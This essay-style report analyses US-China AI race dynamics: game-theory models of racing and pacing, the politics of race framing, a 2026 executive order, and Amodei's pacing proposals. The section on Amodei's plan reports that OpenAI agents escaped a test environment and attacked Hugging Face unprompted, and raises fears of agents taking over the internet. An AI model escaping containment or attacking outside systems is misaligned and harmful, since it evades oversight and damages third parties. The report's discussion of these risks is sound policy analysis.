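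The race gets worse when a player believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, going first is worth an extra 20, because it prevents the more dangerous deployment. If the loss would be 400, going first is worth an extra 40, so the more the player fears a disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. If both sides think they are the safer one, both speed up. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Congress that the United States could manage the risks of AI at home but not in China, and anyone who believes this has the same kind of reason to race.

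Sharing the prize would discourage premature deployment. In the original example, if the second player were sure to get about 44% of the AI's value, neither would deploy before it was in their joint interest. If the prize were split equally, going first would bring no advantage. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the winning democracies to share the benefits of AI, but neither has offered nearly as much as 44%. Tan also considers making each player pay a deposit that it would lose by deploying without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of the disaster, but Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the disaster were global ruin.

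### Racing and pacing over time

Governments and companies can change course as they learn what their rivals are doing, but a model with a single choice leaves this out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's model is ahead of safety knowledge, disaster may strike at a yearly rate, called the hazard, and end both firms' profits. Pacing here means both firms advance at speed g, so safety knowledge keeps up.

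Fudenberg and Koh model firms, and they say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to hold back, but it might also value military power in ways that a profit formula doesn't include.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and let the hazard be a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. As multiples of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth:

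- both racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)
- both pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in any year.

Above this threshold, pacing becomes an equilibrium. If one firm speeds up, the other sees it and follows, so both end up racing. But racing also remains an equilibrium. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because the rival's capability keeps rising and reducing the firm's profits. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 a year if α is 0.5 and β is 0.3.

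The table uses these numbers and a discount rate of 0.3.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. This is the same problem as in the world of trust, so an agreement to slow down could succeed without changing either firm's interests. In the top row, an agreement would fail because each firm would rather race even if it were certain the other would keep its word.

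Even when the hazard is high, whether firms slow down depends on how far their models are already ahead of safety knowledge, because those models go on creating risk during a pause. With a hazard of 0.15, two equal firms would pause only if safety work could catch up within about a year. With a hazard of 0.30, they would wait up to about 2.3 years. If catching up would take longer, both would keep racing, because they expect a disaster to strike before waiting pays off. By this reasoning, putting off a slowdown is itself dangerous, since firms that would have slowed down last year may see no point in doing so next year.

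### If allies merged or shared safety work

None of these models includes a group of allies facing an outside rival, so their lessons for pooling are indirect. Fewer teams usually means less danger. If four allied developers merged and left one rival outside, the number of teams in the 2013 model would fall from five to two. With the numbers used earlier, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to zero if no team knew any team's capability, and from 67% to 42% if every team knew every team's capability.

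A merger that creates a strong second competitor could have the opposite effect. Suppose an American developer is 0.6 ahead of its Chinese rival and enmity is at its maximum, so the American developer sets its safety level at 0.6. Middle powers then build a joint model, as the Oxford blueprint proposes, that comes within 0.2 of the American one. If the middle powers minded an American victory as much as China does, the American developer would cut its safety level to 0.2. If they minded it only a quarter as much, they would not cut corners to prevent it, and the developer could stay at 0.6. Treating allies well therefore has a safety benefit, and the American order of 12 June worked against that benefit.

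The effect of a merger also depends on whether it adds resources or only combines them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes development faster and more dangerous, and consolidation sometimes improves welfare. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. Allies might therefore make AI safer by merging to avoid duplicating work, but might not if they merged to spend more.

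Sharing safety research looks more promising. If it raised the speed of safety progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model from 0.5 to 0.75, both thresholds would halve, to 0.05 and 0.125 a year. At a hazard of 0.15, racing would then no longer be an equilibrium. But the same safety knowledge protects both firms in this model, so the result applies to allies only if they also share their research with China. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as capability gets further ahead of safety, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, however fast safety work goes.

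Shared responsibility can also make each side less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a race in which the risk of disaster depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them, the same free riding that weakens alliances. Each takes half the precautions it would if only the winner's mattered, provided that both states' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own capability.

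*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes an alternative in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side would lose by breaking it. The American chip controls withhold technology rather than offer it in exchange for restraint.

### Hidden progress

Companies often have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh examine this by adding a delay before a new model comes into use and the rival can see it. With this delay, a firm that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead that it keeps even after the rival finds out.

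With the earlier numbers, a hazard of 0.15 and a delay of L years before each firm discovers the other's progress, secretly racing is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L) and pacing is worth 5. The two are equal when L is about 1.8, so pacing can survive if the delay is within 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the level where pacing becomes possible, the limit is about four months. Above the upper threshold of 0.25, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even if the other firm never finds out.

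These delays depend on invented numbers, and this version of the model counts risk only from AI systems in use. If an AI system did harm inside the company before its release, secret racing would be more dangerous for the firm itself.

In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms also distrust each other. Each suspects that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If trust is low, both race until disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is very fast.

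Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both players are far from AGI, since neither needs to fear a surprise. But near the end, a trailing player that sees its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if nobody can check what the governments are doing, each gains by advancing, whatever the other does.

The 2013 warning about too much knowledge is compatible with the case for openness because the two concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when teams make a single choice already knowing how capable their rivals are. Knowing that a rival is close can cause a race. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether a firm can see that its rival has sped up while there is still time to respond. A race can continue because firms are unable to see whether a rival has slowed down.

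Allies that hide their models and methods to protect a lead make theft harder, but they also give China less reason to believe any promise to slow down. As a partial solution, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator track progress inside a company, such as METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluator could report how capable a model is without revealing how it works, though Beijing would need some reason to trust an American evaluator.

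### Unequal fears

Nobody has measured how dangerous frontier AI is, and there is no agreement on how much harm losing control of it would do, so these models cannot establish whether the United States and China would gain by racing today. Most also assume that both players see the danger in the same way. In a case based on Roussel and colleagues' appendix, a government that put C at 10 would pause and one that put it at 1 would race, whatever happened. The first government's caution would make the second more likely to win. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough, and could help the more reckless one.

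A country also contains many players. American developers mostly race one another, so an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not slow them unless their own government made them comply. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with elections, which can reward a policy that harms the country years later.

Players act on their beliefs about rivals, which can be wrong. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay to allow more calculations and tests. The team found ignition very improbable but remained worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Germany was not close to a bomb, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if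 he had known the Germans would fail.

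## Race framing and the regulation of AI

Mistaken beliefs about a rival can distort laws as well as weapons programmes. A legislator who keeps hearing that China is about to overtake the United States may reject a safety rule that would have done the country very little harm.

Race framing means describing technological development as a race with a rival state, whether or not it is one. Its effects are easy to confuse with those of the rivalry itself. If a three-month safety test would let a Chinese company sell a better model first, a government has a reason to skip the test, however its ministers talk about AI. If China is too far behind to benefit, but ministers skip the test because they see every delay as a defeat, the framing is the cause.

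In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race carries risks beyond those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, took up their point and argued that a race, whether real or only a narrative, makes technical precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

### The critics' argument

Critics of race framing make three main claims:

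1. It makes regulation look like surrender, because any rule that slows American developers seems to help China.
2. It suits companies and politicians who gain from light rules, so they promote it whether or not it is true.
3. It can bring about the race it describes, because China may start racing if it believes the United States already is.

They conclude that governments regulate AI less, and hurry more, than the actual rivalry justifies.

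The second claim explains why the story might spread even if it were false, but it is not evidence that the story is false, since a company can profit from a true warning. The first and third claims don't depend on anyone's motives, so they would still matter if everyone who spoke of a race were sincere.

### Who promoted the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced the history of the story of an AI race in a 2026 study, using evidence including newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. One of them describes the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The story took hold in the United States in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, companies and officials have used it to ask for very different things.

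| Date | Who used the argument | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, speaking to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, speaking to the Senate | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
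| Early 2020s | The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| 2024 | A campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules |

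Sam Altman told officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments mention China more than 30 times and refer to it in every proposal.

Some officials clearly believed in the race. The news site Axios reported in January 2025 that senior members of the Biden administration said privately that they had calculated every move to stop China from getting there first. Amadori and colleagues cite this report, although they think the race for global dominance was a fiction at first and largely still is.

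A history of public statements can show who used an argument and what they asked for, but not how much difference the argument made. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI had lobbied for an increase, but the technology had also become far more useful. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the bill had many opponents besides those who mentioned China. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, researchers would have to compare similar campaigns that did and did not mention it, including campaigns that failed.

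Politicians and witnesses also used China as an example of how not to regulate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, found a recurring belief that American AI companies do necessary work for the country and promote its values. It calls this belief AI nationalism. One witness, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia AI, agreed that something had to be done but warned against copying Chinese regulations. An opponent of regulation could therefore object that a rule would let China get ahead, or that it was too much like China's own rules.

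### Would deregulation help to win a race?

One of Trump's first acts in office was to withdraw President Biden's order on AI, which had required basic safety reports from developers. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, link this and later steps towards deregulation to the idea of a race with China, which they think is neither real nor worth running.

The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, leaves aside whether there is a race and asks whether weaker rules would help a country win one. His target is the view that an extra month of speed is always worth more to national security than any danger that oversight could prevent. He calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice". It needs three assumptions:

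1. A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows developers down considerably.
3. The lead makes the country safer, even after counting the dangers that regulation would have reduced.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead, but measuring it in months also gives him some support, because Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind since 2023. However, someone who wants to keep even a short lead can reply that the United States must always move quickly because it cannot build up extra lead time.

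His case against the second assumption relies heavily on environmental law. He cites a research review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, and he argues that clear rules help companies by reducing uncertainty. This evidence is weaker for AI, where companies replace their best models within months and a short delay matters more to them than to a carmaker.

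He is most convincing on the third assumption. A country can race ahead and still suffer cyberattacks, biological attacks or AI that nobody controls. He wants to keep safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to turn an AI model's advice into a weapon. Companies that sell DNA bear the burden of screening, so it need not slow AI developers. A government that dropped such a rule to win the race would make its country less safe without speeding up AI development.

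Abiri's main example from Congress is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it, and Senator Ted Cruz titled a hearing on AI policy "Winning the AI Race". The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a larger bill, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July (Excélsior, *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*).

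Samm Sacks, an analyst at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal would get it done. The Senate vote is a clear exception. But Trump later pursued much the same aim without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He exempted laws that protect children.

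### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026, Trump postponed an order on AI oversight, telling reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The White House had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign it on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

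The draft order was mild. Most of it directed government agencies to improve their own defences against hackers. Developers could also choose to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them. The draft expressly ruled out a licensing system.

David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could become mandatory licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

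Other people gave simpler explanations. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Another asked why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding security flaws, normally a job for the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies. In Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some sources said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. The race was the public reason for the delay and one of Sacks's reasons, but it may not have been the deciding one.

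Trump's supporters disagreed about the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign it. A few days earlier, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory tests of advanced models. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) also described a split between the technology executives who lobbied against the order and the many Trump supporters who favour regulating AI.

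Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The new text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The signed version cut the longest review from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions "global AI dominance" and theft by adversaries but does not name China.

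Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico called the shorter review the AI industry's latest victory. Some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR considered it only a minor win, writing that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document.

The change from 90 days to 30 could matter to the American lead. If every American developer delayed every release by 90 days, a seven-month lead in released models would fall to about four months. It would not shrink further, because the delays would not add up from one model to the next. A 30-day delay would leave about six months. When the lead is only four months, as it has been at its narrowest, a 90-day delay would remove most of it. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since developers could train their next model during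 the review and Chinese companies could not distil a model before its release.

China's position and the American talk of a race changed little in those 12 days. The president had the same stated aim of being ahead of China when he refused to sign the order and when he later signed it. Race framing may have helped to shorten the review, but it did not stop the government from setting one up.

The race does not fully explain why the review was voluntary, either. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that existing law gives the president no obvious way to make developers hand over their models. On this view, a voluntary system was the most Trump could create without Congress.

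Ten days after he signed it, his administration issued the export order that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. The order set back a leading American developer more abruptly than a voluntary review would have. The administration seems to have stopped worrying about the lead once it had a specific security threat to deal with.

By autumn the White House again preferred light regulation of AI. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies volunteered to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

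### Can talk of a race create one?

American talk of a race could create one only if Chinese leaders heard it, believed that it described what the United States is doing, and sped up in response.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, begins by declaring a race for global dominance. It came out a few days before a major AI conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, who attended the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that if officials in Beijing think the United States will never slow down, colleagues who favour caution may find it harder to persuade them.

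There is little sign of the third step. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's compute into one programme, which a large state effort to build AGI would require. China has not abandoned regulation to keep up, either. Since 2023 it has required companies to register generative AI services with its internet regulator. David Sacks complained in 2025 that Biden's order had held back American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same. China already had compulsory rules, though they also serve censorship and are not equivalent to the safety reports Biden wanted.

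If China did start racing, it would be hard to tell whether American talk of a race was to blame. Export controls deprive Chinese companies of chips, which would give Beijing a reason to respond even if nobody in Washington had ever mentioned a race. China can also see American companies' huge spending on data centres. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that nearly all the people who constructed and promoted the race story have ties to the United States. That would make the United States largely responsible for the story, but it would not show that the story caused China's decisions.

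### Rules in allied countries

The American government has pressed its allies to regulate AI less. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". His argument against regulation was mainly about growth, though he also mentioned rivalry, saying that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda.

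The Pax Silica statement on AI opportunity, which MLex summarised as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, gives investment and innovation as its reasons, not rivalry with China. Its wording is too loose to make any of the governments that accepted it repeal a law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The proposal at first looks like a stronger case of race framing. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and presented the wider package as a way to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had earlier called for "simplification" and by October was openly advocating deregulation, as AI Accountability Lab notes in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*.

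Competitiveness is a kind of rivalry, but Europe's strongest competitors in AI are American. The EU eased its rules on everyday uses of AI and kept those for the most capable models. A government that feared losing a race to China would be expected to ease the rules on its frontier developers first. However, the EU has few frontier developers, so the rules it kept fall mostly on American companies.

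AI Accountability Lab's research also suggests that the usual argument against European rules is economic. The lab looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases, according to Irish Tech News. Arguments that "regulation stifles innovation" and complaints about "red tape" were among the most common, and neither depends on there being a Chinese rival. Because none of the four events took place in the United States, the count is weak evidence of how often American lobbyists mention China.

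Race framing affects American policy on international rules more directly. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly warned that global governance of AI could hold the United States back in its race with China. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Excélsior's Spanish-language report says instead that he opposed "strict" regulation, an objection that would also cover national laws.

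Other governments have continued to write principles for AI anyway. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) examined 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the G20. He found that the bodies increasingly agreed on aims such as accountability and data protection, although he had expected rivalry between the United States and China to split them. He thinks Western governments overlook this work because they see only a race between two powers. However, such aims are much easier to agree on than to enforce against frontier developers, most of which are in the United States or China.

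A longer American review could also have hindered allies that test models themselves. One industry source told Axios that companies might have been unable to share a model with allied governments during the draft order's 90-day period. The final order reduced this problem by shortening the review, but the American government still reviews models first.

### The same story has supported stricter rules

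People who believe the United States is in an AI race with China disagree about what the race requires. Under Biden, officials feared that China might reach AGI first and restricted its access to chips. Under Trump, David Sacks has argued that winning means getting the world to use American technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to American leadership, but Anthropic argues for tighter chip controls and Nvidia argues against them.

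The Trump administration has not consistently favoured chip sales over controls. In November it restricted China's remote use of American chips in other countries' data centres, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

These examples show that race framing does not always lead to less regulation. Critics still have a narrower point, because people have mostly used the framing to argue for rules on what reaches China and against rules on what American developers do at home. But it could also justify some domestic rules. If a company lets a Chinese spy copy its best model, the United States immediately loses much of its lead, so a government that wanted to win should require companies to protect their model weights.

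Another reply is that politicians talk about rivalry because it is real. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that AI could greatly increase a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the case for comparing AI to the Cold War and finds many ways to challenge it.

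Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about the rivalry, not every safety rule necessarily puts the lead at risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race but denies that safety rules would lose it. It says the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. Epoch AI's newer estimate is about seven times, which is still a large advantage. Politicians should weigh the delay each rule would cause against the danger it would remove. Race framing does harm when it leads them to skip that comparison and assume that any delay is too long.

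### Does race framing change people's minds?

Many Americans, especially Republicans, want their country to lead in AI. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10 (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

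Wanting to lead in AI does not make people oppose safety rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in an April 2026 survey that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar preference in seven countries, including China. Participants saw hypothetical policies whose features varied at random, so that the study could measure how much each feature mattered. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

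None of these surveys shows what happens when people hear about a race. An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a research centre that studies AI governance, comes closer. All the participants, who were American, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three messages:

- an American security official urging the country to invest heavily and stay ahead of China
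- Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
- a similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The official's message did little to change opinions. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%. Participants did not generally see military spending and cooperation with China as alternatives, and many supported both.

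The result suggests that nationalist appeals have limited power, but it does not show the effect of race framing itself, because even the people who received none of the three messages had read that an arms race was beginning. The questions were about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules for developers.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about the pace of AI development before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14%, to 33%. This suggests that mentioning China can change some people's minds, although two-thirds still did not choose the fastest option. But the poll had no comparison group, and people may change an answer simply because a pollster raises a subject and asks again.

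A better experiment would describe the same safety rule to three randomly chosen groups. The first would read only about the rule, the second would also learn how many months China is behind, and the third would read the same facts as the second, described as a race. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of knowing about the rivalry, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the framing. The participants should include legislators and officials as well as voters, because a few people with access to the president may have been enough to stop the May signing.

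## Pacing within the lead, and agreement with the rival

Someone who believes the United States is in a race with China can still want it to slow down, because whoever is ahead has time to spare. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. If a bloc of democracies is nine months ahead, its developers can spend six months testing and repairing their models and still be three months ahead.

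Slowing down within the lead works only if the rival does not speed up and the bloc has measured its lead correctly. Suppose the bloc believes it is nine months ahead and its developers work at half speed for a year, losing six months of progress. If Chinese developers work a quarter faster than usual during that year, they gain another three months and draw level. If the lead was really five months, Chinese developers end the year a month ahead without speeding up.

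### How much time the United States has

American officials disagree about the size of the lead. David Sacks put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Trump said in September that it was at least a year and that some people put it at two years, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

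Epoch AI's average of seven months compares models' release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) argues that this understates the lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese developers tend to hurry theirs out. It adds two months, for a lead of nine. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. If he is right, a government could not enforce a rule that let developers slow down only by the length of their lead.

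It is also unclear whether China would keep up its speed if the United States slowed. Chinese developers distil American models, hear about new methods and buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap.

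If Chinese developers depend this heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Erasing the lead would also take a large cut in compute. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling contributes equally to the lead, each accounts for about three months. American developers could then give up half their compute and lose only about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute, or on using AI to do AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer tests would probably leave the true gap about the same.

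Evidence on distillation is scarce, however, and the defences against it are changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Successful defences would lengthen the American lead, but Chinese developers would then rely on their own work, so an American slowdown would no longer slow them. Each month of American delay would therefore shorten the lead by a full month.

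### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made pacing a public issue with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too simple to teach developers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

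Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

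He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take long enough to make each one safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would, he thinks, greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the present lead on most estimates, so slowing down within the lead cannot buy all the time he wants. His plan has three steps:

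1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because competition law restricts such agreements.
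3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China's progress limits the second step. Amodei argues that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Those projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding and might give China the power to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*) by tightening controls on chips and chip-making machines, stopping smuggling, and blocking Chinese use of data centres abroad. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he thinks such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

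Amodei describes global agreements of increasing ambition. Governments could ban particular uses, such as making biological weapons, or use a common standard to test models for severe dangers. A more ambitious agreement could limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. He wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so narrow that cheating would not give either side an overwhelming military advantage.

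The policy researcher Aditya Sinha doubts that anyone could verify the speed limit. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, he notes that the 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where AI is building its successor looks the same from outside as one where AI is answering users' questions.

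Chips are easier to count than improvements in software. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a group of researchers propose that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. Training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of the older chips for months or years, which a government would struggle to hide. America's allies could help enforce this, since ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. But Huawei already makes AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines. Unless Beijing agreed to stop that production, the pause would restrict the United States more than China.

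### The November sequel

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined legislation to carry out the plan in the United States. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them, and the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

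Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reply to people who worry about China, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes as brief in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He backed three bills, including the MATCH Act on chip-making machines.

The proposed wait could use up the lead faster than a delay in releasing models would. A company can build its next model while it tests the last one for release, but under the speed limit each generation would have to wait for the one before. If a generation normally takes six months, a 90-day wait could stretch that to nine, and a seven-month lead would be gone by the third generation. The lead would shrink by less than this in practice, because developers could keep working with their older models and Chinese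 companies would have fewer new ones to copy.

*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a milder version that Anthropic has adopted for itself. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, though Anthropic's nearest competitors are American.

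### Support, refusal and suspicion

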